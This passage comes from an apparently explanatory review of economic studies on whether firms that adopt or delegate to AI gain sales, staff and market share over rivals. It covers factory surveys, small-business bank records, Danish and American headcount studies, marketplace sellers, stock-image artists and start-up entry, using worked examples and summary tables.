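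If rivals buy the same tool, a company that refuses it faces a cost disadvantage of 0.8 per cent in this example. That could still hurt a company with thin margins. If it normally makes a profit of $300,000 a year and prices fall by the full saving, its profit drops by $80,000, or more than a quarter. The same disadvantage would hardly matter to a business with wide margins.

The calculation also leaves out gains that do not come from saving time. A faster reply might win an order, and AI might make a new product possible. The startups in Kim, Kim and Koning's trial seem to have gained mostly in this way, since they used AI more in product development and strategy and their demand for staff was no lower.

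### Whether the tested models were too weak

Most of these experiments tested systems much weaker than the agents of late 2026, though their publication dates often make the systems seem newer. The customer support study appeared in a journal in February 2025, but its data come from 2020 to 2022, according to AI Native Landscape's page on *Generative AI at Work*. The Alibaba paper came out in May 2026, but the trial ran in August 2024. Cruces and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) observes that the well-known studies all tested tools that complete text or answer questions, not agents.

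The objection is right about the size of the effects on tasks. In Demirer and colleagues' data, saved code changes rose by about 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 per cent once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180 per cent once they added agents that work alone. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and estimated that those who adopted coding agents completed about 24 per cent more code changes than they otherwise would have. That study was not randomised either. They also found that engineers were much more likely to try an agent when many of their colleagues already used it, so imitation drives adoption inside firms as well as between them.

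Even with better models, doing a task more efficiently does not always raise a firm's profits, because rivals can buy the same models. AI that can do more of the tasks would change the calculation. If agents halved the cost of work that makes up 60 per cent of the company's budget, the company would save 30 per cent, and a rival without agents would be in serious trouble unless its customers had few alternatives.

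The bottleneck in software therefore gives the competitive argument some support. If human review limits how much a company can release, a company that lets AI review its code could pull ahead of one that keeps human reviewers. That would depend on how many errors the human reviewers catch and what those errors would cost the company. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so their estimates cannot show which company would do better.

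Few trials of AI agents come close to testing whether markets favour AI-reliant firms. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired people with either an AI agent or another person to make advertisements. Teams with AI delegated more, produced more advertisements and wrote better text, but made worse images. In a 17-day trial at Alibaba, 302 workers supervised an AI agent while 345 handled all chats themselves, so no group let the AI work unsupervised. Alibaba gave the system to every worker the day after the trial ended, which left little time to study the results first.

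Trials of newer agents are under way. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a randomised field test of an AI sales agent. *Creating AI Coworkers*, a trial at a large consulting firm, runs from July 2026 to July 2027 and gives half of the employees credit for training AI agents on their own knowledge. The trial may show how to get staff to build useful agents, but a trial inside one firm cannot show whether the firm takes clients from its rivals. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign competing firms to keep or drop human approval and then track their sales. METR's experience suggests they should do this soon, because firms that depend on agents may refuse to join a group that has to work without them.

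## Company records before and after adoption

So far, few trials have randomly assigned AI to whole businesses, and those have been short, so economists also study firms that chose to adopt it. They compare accounts, payrolls and bank records from before and after adoption, often for thousands of firms. These records can show whether adopters did better than other firms, but it is much harder to tell whether AI was the reason. The studies disagree even about whether adopters end up with more or fewer staff.

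### Which firms adopt

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, dated AI adoption at 13,331 listed companies worldwide from their earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. They used a language model to search the transcripts, and counted a company as an adopter once it had described using or investing in AI in two successive quarters. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other companies before that point. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found a similar pattern among American listed companies. Those that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, were larger and more valuable, and spent more on research, than those that did not.

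In American factories, earlier productivity did not predict AI use, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, 22.8 per cent of which used some form of AI in 2021. Larger plants and those with well-organised production management were more likely to use it. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues) found a similar pattern among Danish firms, where size, digital infrastructure and an educated workforce mattered more for adoption than performance did.

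These findings are compatible because the factory researchers compared plants of similar size, industry and management, while Rice and Guerrini first compared all adopters with all other companies. Firms seem to adopt AI because they have the money, data and skilled staff to do so, not because they have just had a few good years. But these resources also help a firm grow without AI, so a fair comparison still has to adjust for them.

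### The productivity J-curve

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it is made too soon after adoption. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a technology with broad uses, such as electricity or computing, benefits firms only after they have reorganised their work around it. Measured productivity falls after adoption and rises later, forming a J shape on a graph.

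Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 100 units a day. The factory moves ten of them off the line to photograph defects and rewrite procedures for an AI inspection system, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten workers are doing useful work that the accounts do not include in output. A year later they are back on the line and the factory makes 110 units a day, so measured productivity is 10 per cent above its starting level. This overstates the improvement because the accounts do not treat the earlier work as an investment that made the gain possible.

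In this example, part of the dip is an accounting error. But a firm may also suffer real losses while it learns to use a new system, for instance if the system rejects good parts or staff keep running the old process as a backup. The distinction matters to economists who measure productivity, but much less to the factory's bank, because in either case the factory has only 90 units to sell and has to pay its bills until output recovers.

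The theory also makes disappointing results easy to excuse, because anyone who expects AI to pay off eventually can describe an early loss as the bottom of the J-curve. To test that explanation, researchers have to follow the same firms for years, including those that never recover.

### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve inside firms. They used the same 2021 factory survey, which asked how much plants relied on AI for work such as quality control, maintenance and production scheduling. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012, and measured the firms' growth from 2017 to 2021.

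All of these data predate ChatGPT. Letting an AI system adjust a machine's settings is closer to delegation than having a chatbot draft letters. But the survey's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so the results are not specifically about delegation.

Plants one standard deviation (a common unit of spread) above the average in AI use had about 10 per cent more value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for size, industry and a few other characteristics. After they also adjusted for management, plant age and capital, plants with one standard deviation more AI had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity, meaning they produced less from the same labour and capital. When the researchers compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, the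 loss was about 2 per cent.

A third method gave a loss of 44 per cent. It uses an instrument, a factor that affects adoption but should not affect productivity in any other way. The instrument was whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption. Plants whose managers did not name this barrier used slightly more AI (0.083 standard deviations) and had about 6 per cent less value added than otherwise similar plants. If that small increase in AI use caused the whole difference in value added, the effect of AI must be very large.

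The 44 per cent figure is sensitive to error, however. The method estimates the effect of a full standard deviation of AI by multiplying the small difference between the two groups by about 12, which also multiplies any error. If managers who saw no lack of expertise were overconfident, for example, the effects of their overconfidence would be counted as effects of AI. McElheran and colleagues ran several checks that support the instrument. They also apply the estimate only to marginal adopters, about 3 per cent of plants, which would not have adopted AI if they had lacked the expertise. For ordinary adopters, a loss of 1 or 2 per cent is the better estimate.

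Older plants lost the most productivity. At plants more than 25 years old, AI displaced established management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with production workers and making sure they knew their targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the productivity loss at these plants to this change, though an April 2025 abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at about a third. In the comparison of 2012 with 2017, the estimates imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity at older ones. Firms that were trying to enter new markets also lost less productivity.

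A plant's loss may overstate the loss to the company that owns it. Plants without AI were more productive if other plants in the same company used it. The estimated gain is about 40 per cent, but it comes from a similar instrument and deserves the same caution. Competition selects among companies, so a company could come out ahead even if its first plant to use AI did badly.

Early adopters later grew faster. Between 2017 and 2021, firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 gained about 0.8 per cent in employment and 0.5 per cent in sales relative to others. This fits the rising part of the J-curve, but the advantage is small. A firm four standard deviations above the average in AI use would have gained only about 2 per cent in sales over the four years, relative to the average firm. By the earlier calculation, even an advantage of 2 per cent every year would take decades to shift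 a market.

### Firms that did not survive the dip

The later growth figures cover only firms that still existed in 2021. Leaving out closed firms can make adoption look profitable even when adopters as a group have lost business. Suppose 100 factories adopt AI and 100 do not, and each starts with $10 million in sales.

| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that close | 20 | 5 |
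| Sales growth at each survivor | 20% | 5% |
| Total sales at the start | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Total sales at the end | $960 million | $997.5 million |

Business moved away from the adopters, because the growth of the 80 survivors did not make up for the 20 closures. The Price equation counts a closed firm as having lost all its business (*w* = 0), so the selection term in this market is negative. A researcher who studied only the survivors would conclude that adopters grew four times as fast.

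McElheran and colleagues describe the later growth as conditional on survival, and say that their long-run estimates are probably still biased upward. But they do not estimate whether adopters were more likely to close. The sales advantage is only 0.5 per cent, so an extra half a percentage point of closures over four years would cancel it if the closed firms were of average size. The study therefore provides good evidence that AI had early costs in factories, but it does not show whether adopters as a group gained business.

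### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

The best-known positive result also predates generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina et al., 2024) measured a company's AI investment by the share of its employees who listed AI skills on their résumés. Companies that invested more grew faster in both sales and employment, according to the summary in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). Babina and colleagues link this growth to new products.

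This finding supports the competitive argument because it concerns sales. But a company with many AI specialists usually develops its own systems, which a rival cannot copy by buying a subscription. The companies in the study were also large and publicly listed. The result may have little bearing on a mid-sized insurer that gives its staff a chatbot.

Rice and Guerrini found a less favourable pattern when they allowed for sorting. They paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same broad sector, of similar size, past growth and profit margins, that had not adopted AI by the study's definition. After adoption, the adopters' sales and employment each grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than those of their matches.

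The results changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Before then, adopters' sales grew about 1.75 points a year more slowly than their matches', and their employment grew at about the same rate. Since then, the difference in sales growth has been too small to distinguish from zero, while adopters' employment growth has been about 0.7 points lower. Their sales per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, though the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers interpret this as the end of a J-curve dip and the first signs of companies using AI in place of staff.

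Managers whose sales are slowing may talk more about AI on earnings calls to reassure investors, which would make AI appear to cause a slowdown that had already begun. The comparison companies may also be using AI without discussing it. If the recent pattern is real, though, adopters now need fewer new staff to keep pace with the comparison companies. That could become a cost advantage, but it has not yet brought a detectable gain in sales.

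Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues report a clearer benefit in a Bank for International Settlements working paper. They studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, and used adoption rates among similar American firms as an instrument for adoption in Europe. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent with no loss of jobs, and they attribute the gain to more capital per worker. The instrument is useful because a European firm's own success cannot affect how many American firms use AI. The estimate could still be wrong if industries where Americans adopted AI early were becoming more productive everywhere for other reasons. A gain of 4 per cent would be worth having, but it is far smaller than existing differences in productivity among firms in the same industry.

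### Small businesses that pay for AI every month

The most recent evidence on sales comes from bank records. JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) used transactions by about 124,000 American small businesses to compare those that paid for AI regularly with those that had only tried it. Regular users took in about $47,000 more in their first year, according to Lichtenberg's *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds* (2026). That is about 4 per cent of the $1.2 million that the average regular user had taken in the year before.

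Expenses rose by about $31,000, and the Institute describes profit margins as "largely unchanged". The businesses devoted a larger share of their card spending to software and digital marketing. Some of their new revenue may therefore have come from advertising, which can win customers from rivals whether or not AI wrote the advertisements.

Businesses eight or more years old had no statistically significant gain in revenue at any point in 18 months. In the last six months, businesses aged four to seven years were 7.3 per cent ahead of the comparison group, and younger ones were 6.1 per cent ahead. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have established processes that make AI harder to integrate, but that this cannot be tested with the data. The same explanation fits the older factories. Two very different sets of firms, using different kinds of AI, show a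 similar pattern by age, which makes it less likely that either result is due to chance.

Comparing regular users with businesses that had tried AI removes some of the selection bias, because owners in both groups were curious enough to pay for it at least once. But an owner whose sales are falling may cancel the subscription to save money, while one whose business is growing may keep it without much thought. Some of the 4 per cent therefore probably reflects how the businesses were already doing rather than the effect of AI.

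If the gain is real, it could shift business towards young firms even if older ones also adopt AI. Young firms already adopt it faster. According to JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* (2026), 10 per cent of businesses founded in 2025 had adopted AI within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach that level. But the records do not show whether the younger firms' extra revenue came from older competitors or from new demand.

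### The dispute over headcount

Three studies of staffing reach different conclusions. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found almost no effect in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, all working in occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Employment and wage bills changed by the same amount at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at those that did not. The estimates for earnings and hours rule out average effects of more than 2 per cent.

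About 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether these tasks brought in more revenue, because their financial data on firms ended in 2022. The contrast between workplaces that promoted chatbots and those that did not was also weaker than it sounds, because about 40 per cent of workers in the second group had still used chatbots at work.

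In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, found a substantial effect on firms' workforces in the same country. They identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and projected each firm's workforce from its 2021 and 2022 trend. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, adopters' workforces were 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff fell behind, because they hired less rather than dismissing more people.

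A firm can fall behind its earlier growth trend and still grow. If a firm with 50 employees had been growing by 10 per cent a year, three more years at that rate would bring it to 67. At 6 per cent a year it would reach 60, about 11 per cent below trend but still ten more than at the start. The method also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without AI, but a small firm that grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022 might well have slowed down anyway. Comparing adopters with non-adopters corrects for this only if, without AI, growth would have slowed equally in both groups. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI and decide to hire less as parts of the same plan.

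Kharazian and colleagues found the opposite among American firms that spend heavily on AI. For 21,559 firms, they matched payment records from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, to staff numbers that Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Over the first two years after adoption, the third of adopters with the highest AI spending per employee had 10.2 per cent more staff than similar firms that would later spend heavily but had not yet adopted. They detected no change among firms that spent less.

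| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Danish workplaces with workers in 11 exposed occupations | Danish firms in an official survey | American firms with Ramp and Revelio records |
| What counts as adoption | The employer encourages chatbot use | First reported use of AI in 2023 | Regular payments for AI |
| Comparison | Workplaces that do not encourage it | Own earlier trend, relative to firms without AI | Firms that adopt later |
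| Records end | December 2024 | Late 2025 | February 2026 |

Some of the conflict comes from these differences. The Danish gap widened during 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's records end, but it was already about 6 per cent after two years, so the dates are probably not the whole explanation. Ramp's customers are also unlike the average Danish firm. Kharazian and colleagues say their sample probably leans towards technology-minded firms and office work, and the growth in staff was concentrated in the information sector.

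Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of the bias from differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't, but it does not account for why a firm adopted when it did. A startup that has just raised $20 million may use the money both to subscribe to several AI services and to hire 30 people in the same few months.

The definition of heavy spending may add to the problem. Kharazian and colleagues divide a firm's AI spending in its first three months by its headcount in the month before adoption. If a firm with ten employees immediately hires ten more and buys everyone a subscription, its spending per original employee is twice what it would have been without the hiring. Fast-growing firms are therefore more likely to count as heavy spenders. The later adopters they are compared with may have a similar burst of hiring still to come.

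Ramp also has a commercial interest in the result. Two of the three authors work there, and the company processes the payments that the study associates with growth, so it presumably benefits when customers buy more AI. The third author works at Revelio Labs, which supplied the staffing data. But the authors also report that they found no growth among lighter users and that adopters were already growing faster, neither of which helps sell AI. The possible bias in how they define heavy use is a stronger reason for doubt than where they work.

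### Which kind of success matters

A fall in headcount can mean that a firm is losing customers or that it is replacing staff with AI. According to the competitive argument, firms will replace staff with AI, and those that need fewer people will win. The Danish central bank's result therefore does not count against the argument, and Ramp's result does not clearly support it.

Suppose a firm uses AI to cut its staff from 100 to 80 and keeps the same sales. Its headcount has fallen by a fifth, while its sales per employee have risen by a quarter. Its profit has probably risen too, but its market share has not changed, so no market selection has yet taken place. If AI-reliant firms like this one then lower their prices and take customers from rivals, an employment-weighted measure could still show them declining even as they gained market share.

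Sales are therefore the best measure, provided researchers compare firms in the same market. Executives' own estimates of productivity are a poor substitute. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American finance chiefs in the survey described earlier perceived considerably larger gains than those implied by the changes in revenue and staff that they attributed to AI. For 2025, the implied gains were about 0.8 per cent in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue may catch up later, but so far the perceived gains have not brought in business.

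Profit pays for expansion and helps a firm survive a bad year, but it is a poor guide to which firms are outcompeting others, since a firm may accept low margins in order to grow. The small businesses in the JPMorganChase data grew while their margins hardly changed. That growth would be enough for market selection if they took the sales from competitors.

Comparing survival rates is the most direct test of the claim that firms which resist AI will disappear. This requires many years of data, and researchers have to separate failures from takeovers, because a startup bought for a high price also disappears from the records. None of the main studies here reports whether adopters were more or less likely to close than other firms.

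| Study | Data | Method | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | About 28,500 American factories, 2021 | Adjusted comparison, and an instrument | Total factor productivity | 1.33% lower per standard deviation of AI use; 44% lower for marginal adopters |
| The same | About 55,000 American manufacturing firms, 2017 to 2021 | Comparison of surviving firms | Sales growth | About 0.5% higher per standard deviation |
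| Babina and colleagues | Large listed companies, before generative AI | AI skills on employees' résumés | Sales and employment | Both grew faster at companies that invested more |
| Rice and Guerrini | 13,331 listed companies, 2010 to 2025 | 1,296 adopters matched to similar companies | Yearly growth in sales and employment | Both about 1 point lower; since ChatGPT, only employment growth clearly lower |
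| Aldasoro and colleagues | More than 12,000 EU and US firms | American adoption rates as an instrument | Labour productivity | 4% higher |
| JPMorganChase Institute | About 124,000 American small businesses | Regular users against those that only tried AI | Revenue | About 4% higher in the first year; no significant gain at firms eight or more years old |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces | Difference-in-differences | Earnings and hours | No effect; changes above 2% ruled out |
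| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that adopted in 2023 | Deviation from own trend, relative to non-adopters | Employment | 11% lower by late 2025, only at firms with fewer than 100 staff |
| Kharazian and colleagues | 21,559 American firms | Adopters against later adopters | Headcount | 10.2% higher among heavy spenders; no detectable change among others |

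## Market-wide evidence on entry, exit and shifted sales

Company records can show that a firm sold more after it adopted AI, but not whose customers it gained. Online marketplace records come closer because they cover every seller, including those that never use AI and those that stop selling. Several recent studies use these records and are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether business moves towards AI-reliant firms, although most of the sellers they cover are very small.

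### A marketplace that offered every seller the same AI

Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built an AI system into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024, sellers could use it to create and edit product titles, images and videos. From July 2024, it also wrote daily performance reports, compared a shop with its competitors, suggested products and suppliers, and helped with promotions and customer service. Sellers got one month free, then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month. The platform's records from October 2023 to July 2025 show what each shop used the AI for and what the shop sold, so the researchers did not have to rely on what owners reported.

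The study matched adopters with similar shops and compared the changes in their sales. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent. Nearly all of this came from a 47.0 per cent rise in the number of orders. Adopters reached more customers, changed their products more often and offered better quality and service, while spending less staff time on each order. An instrumental-variable analysis confirmed the main estimate.

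This effect is far larger than the 4 per cent revenue gain among American small businesses that paid for AI. This may be partly because marketplace shoppers find products through listings, so a better listing can bring in orders almost at once. The gains were largest where demand was hard to predict and shoppers had trouble finding suitable products. Some owners may also have started using the AI because they were about to expand anyway, although the instrument should reduce that problem.

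The smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size. In Barwick and colleagues' theoretical model, a shared tool could favour either weaker or better-managed firms. It helps weak firms more because it partly duplicates what capable firms already have, but well-managed firms may be better at choosing which of its output to use. In the Kenyan trial, weaker businesses lost money by following bad advice. The Chinese system mostly did routine work such as preparing listings, where costly mistakes are less likely.

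### Whether the other shops lost sales

Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI "expands markets rather than merely shifting sales from non-adopters to adopters". They compared product categories and found that where buyers and sellers had struggled most to find each other, more new firms entered, more new products appeared and existing firms sold more. But these are totals for whole categories, and a category can grow while the firms in it that don't use AI shrink.

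The 51.6 per cent estimate does not settle the matter either, because it measures the gap between adopters and other shops. Suppose 20 of 100 equally sized shops adopt the AI. The same gap could arise in two ways:

| | Market grows | Market stays the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' sales | +51.6% | +37% |
| Other shops' sales | No change | −9% |
| Total sales | +10% | No change |
| Adopters' share of sales | 20% → 27.5% | 20% → 27.5% |

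Adopters gain the same share of the market in both cases, so the selection term of the Price equation is the same. But a shop without AI earns as much as before in a growing market and could carry on for years, while in a fixed market it loses almost a tenth of its sales. If Barwick and colleagues are right, this marketplace was closer to the growing market, so selection would be mild and would not force anyone to adopt.

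Sales on one platform can also grow at the expense of businesses elsewhere, such as street shops and other websites. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which shares two authors with the Chinese study, reports experiments on a large global retail platform. It warns that some of the extra sales may have been purchases that customers would otherwise have made later or in another product category, and that results from a single platform may not hold in other marketplaces.

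The Chinese result probably generalises best to markets where people buy more when they can find what they want. In car insurance, by contrast, a driver needs one policy per car however well insurers describe their products, so an insurer that gains a customer through AI usually takes that customer from a competitor. The Chinese sellers mostly used AI to prepare material and offer suggestions, so their growth shows that AI can help a small firm win orders, but not that a firm gains by letting AI act without approval.

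### When an advantage survives equal access

If every rival can buy the same $14-a-month tool, any advantage from it may be short-lived. Suppose better photographs move one shop from tenth to second place in a search. Once the other nine shops improve their photographs, it may fall back to tenth while still paying the monthly fee. Some benefits remain when everyone adopts the tool, such as less staff time per order and more satisfied shoppers, but they don't put any shop ahead of its rivals.

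*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a theoretical economy in which firms end up worse off when they all adopt AI. Each firm saves money by replacing workers with AI, but workers who lose their income buy less, which reduces sales at every firm. Better AI makes the problem worse, which the paper calls a "Red Queen" effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in place. A single firm that kept its workers would still face the fall in demand, but with higher costs. Competition could therefore push every firm to automate even if none ended up ahead.

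Some firms can gain a lasting lead from a tool that their rivals also use. An early adopter on a marketplace collects orders and reviews, and keeps them after its rivals have caught up. Firms also differ in how well they use the same software, as in Kenya, and good management is harder to copy than software is to buy. A firm's own data may matter too. The Chinese system combined information from the whole platform with each seller's records, so a shop with years of sales history might get better suggestions than a new one.

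Firms with the same software can also differ in how much they delegate to it. If delegating more were profitable, a cautious firm could catch up just by changing a setting, unless a law, an insurer's conditions or the owner's principles prevented it. Firms that could not make this change would face the strongest competitive pressure, but the marketplace studies do not identify them.

### Artists who lost business to AI images

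Clearer evidence that non-adopters lose business comes from the market for stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies and journalists license for advertisements and articles. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest platforms in this market. The platform announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-generated images and began accepting them six months later, requiring sellers to label them. It banned AI images of branded products for legal reasons, so Goldberg and Lam could compare searches for branded subjects with searches where AI images could compete.

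Where the platform allowed AI, the number of active sellers rose by 88 per cent, or about 940 a month, while the number producing images without AI fell by about 22 per cent. Goldberg and Lam report that total sales rose by 39 per cent and that sales of images made without AI fell by about 32 per cent (converted from their logarithmic scale). The market grew while non-adopters lost business, as the claim about competition predicts.

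The fall in sellers would include artists who switched to AI or uploaded nothing that month, as well as those who closed. The timing also makes the cause uncertain, because the number of artists working without AI had already fallen by about 16 per cent in the six months after the announcement, before AI images were on sale. Some may have left because they expected competition or disliked the policy. Some customers may also have begun to generate their own pictures instead of buying them, in which case artists lost those sales to AI tools rather than to AI-reliant sellers.

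By Goldberg and Lam's measure, the average quality of new images made without AI rose, which suggests that weaker artists were more likely to leave the market. Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that sellers who "were not as competitive before GenAI" were being squeezed out. Strong artists who didn't use AI may therefore have been at less risk than the averages suggest.

Artists without AI fared better in markets for pictures of people, where sellers need a legal release from anyone whose likeness appears. This fits Jedlička's argument that laws can change the course of a technology. In some small niches, production moved almost entirely to AI.

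Even the AI sellers did not necessarily prosper. The platform sets the price of every image, so sellers competed by uploading more images, and each new image became less likely to sell. Goldberg and Lam think the typical seller's revenue may have fallen even though the market grew.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied established artists on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, who did not take up AI as a main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted less and viewers bookmarked their work less often. Illustrators who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back most. Comic artists were less affected, because comics need a consistent style from one picture to the next and AI was worse at maintaining one. Bookmarks measure attention rather than sales, but losing attention can hurt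 artists who earn money from their following.

Existing sellers did better on the platform studied in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), where customers order creative work. Orders and total revenue rose after generative AI arrived, and average prices fell, mainly because more people placed cheap personal orders. Established creators kept most of the market. Together with the stock-image results, this suggests that newcomers with AI do not always displace existing businesses, especially if those businesses can use AI themselves.

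All of this evidence comes from markets where AI can produce the whole product. A bakery or construction firm that refuses AI still sells something software cannot make. The results may be a better guide to translation, simple programming and other services delivered as files.

### Newcomers that start with AI

AI use can also spread because new firms start out using it. Suppose a market has 1,000 firms, 50 of which use AI. Every year 100 firms close, with AI users as likely to close as other firms, and 100 open, 40 of them using AI. After ten years about 280 firms would use AI, even though no firm had adopted it after opening and it had not helped any firm survive.

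This would not be imitation, and it would be selection only if the newcomers took customers from older firms or if firms without AI closed more often. New firms tend to be small, so their share of all business would rise more slowly than their share of all firms.

Three studies suggest that generative AI has led to more new firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 12 million firms that registered in China between 2021 and 2024. It divides the country into cells of about five square kilometres and compares those that had produced at least one AI patent in the 2010s with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about 51,000 extra firms per quarter, or 6.0 per cent of all new firms in the country. The extra firms were all small, with registered capital below a million yuan, and fewer large firms entered. The increase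 was greatest in sectors such as retail and business services. A larger share of founders were starting their first business.

A nearby patent shows that people in the area know about AI, but not that the new firms use it. Cells with patents for other technologies did not have a similar surge, so a general boom in technology districts is a less likely explanation. Some founders might have registered in a technology district instead of on a nearby street, and the method would count their firms as extra. Cai and colleagues checked for such local spillovers.

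Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found a similar increase in the United States. They compared industries by how often people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help with the kinds of task each industry involves. Industries with more of these tasks had 20 per cent more start-ups after ChatGPT's release than industries with fewer. The typical start-up had about 25 per cent fewer employees, but there were enough start-ups to raise total employment at new firms by 7 per cent.

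Bena and colleagues distinguish "AI-enabled" start-ups, which use AI to do familiar work, from "AI-native" ones, which sell products built on it. A two-person accountancy firm that uses AI to prepare tax returns competes directly with established accountancy firms. A firm that sells a new AI design program may have no established competitor, and may help existing businesses by selling to them. The share of start-ups that sell AI products is growing, so an unknown part of the surge in new firms puts little competitive pressure on firms that don't use AI.

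The third study, *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026), uses American applications for the tax number that a business needs before it can employ anyone. Between October 2022 and March 2026, applications grew faster in sectors whose occupations AI can help with. They rose by 46 per cent in professional services and 7 per cent in construction. But the pattern is loose, since applications in finance, the sector most exposed to AI, also rose by only 7 per cent.

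The two American studies differ on timing. Bena and colleagues find an effect that was already significant in the first quarter of 2023 and has grown since. Gallacher finds a weak early effect that faded for about a year, then returned in May 2024 and has lasted. The later effect is easier to attribute to AI, because few people could have planned and founded an AI-based business within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Some applications may also never lead to a firm. Across the whole economy, applications that mentioned plans to pay wages fell, so many of the new businesses may consist of one person.

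### Adoption by year of founding

New businesses seem to be changing the population of firms, since the JPMorganChase Institute found that they adopt AI much sooner than older ones did. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua, 2026) tracked payments for AI by 4.6 million American businesses. It grouped them by founding year and measured how long 10 per cent of each group took to pay for AI at least once. The 2019 group took 77 months, the 2022 group 37 months and the 2025 group about six.

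Most of this difference arises because the older businesses opened before cheap generative AI existed. If each group's age is counted from the middle of its founding year, every group founded from 2019 to 2025 reached 10 per cent between about June and the end of 2025. The groups therefore reached that level at nearly the same time, even though the youngest businesses had been open for only a few months.

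The share of businesses that paid for AI from the start rose from 1.2 per cent of those founded in 2019 to 6.5 per cent of those founded in 2025. This is still below the 17.7 per cent of all small businesses that had paid for AI at some point by December 2025. The comparison is rough, since older businesses have had more time to try AI and the overall rate may exclude those that have closed. Still, it suggests that most of the rise in adoption in these records came from existing businesses that began to pay.

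Wheat and colleagues count a business as an adopter even if it paid for AI once and then cancelled. They also miss the use of free chatbots and AI included in other software. The figures show how often new businesses buy AI, but not how many depend on it.

### Why closures are slow to appear

No study yet shows that ordinary firms are more likely to close because they do not use AI. The stock-image study comes closest, but it can't distinguish artists who gave up from those who switched to AI or uploaded less often. *Adopt or Be Undercut* (2026) predicts that firms without AI will disappear from markets as their rivals' costs fall, but it supports this with short accounts of particular sectors and has no data on closures. Rech, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested whether measures of AI adoption help forecast financial distress at Chinese firms. Even a good forecast would not show that lacking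 AI causes distress, because a firm in trouble may be unable to afford AI.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would check whether firms with little to gain from using AI do worse when rivals in the same industry and province are better placed to use it. Losses at such firms would suggest that the rivals were taking their business. The paper's methods have so far been tried only on simulated firms, so it provides no evidence that this effect exists.

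Even if competition from AI-reliant firms is hurting their rivals, closures would take time. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $60,000 a year and has $100,000 in the bank. Its annual profit then falls by $20,000 each year as customers move to AI-reliant rivals. If the owner takes out all the profit each year, the firm breaks even in the third year and runs out of money in the sixth. A firm that began to lose customers in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, would close in 2028. An owner who accepted a lower income or borrowed against a house could keep it open for longer.

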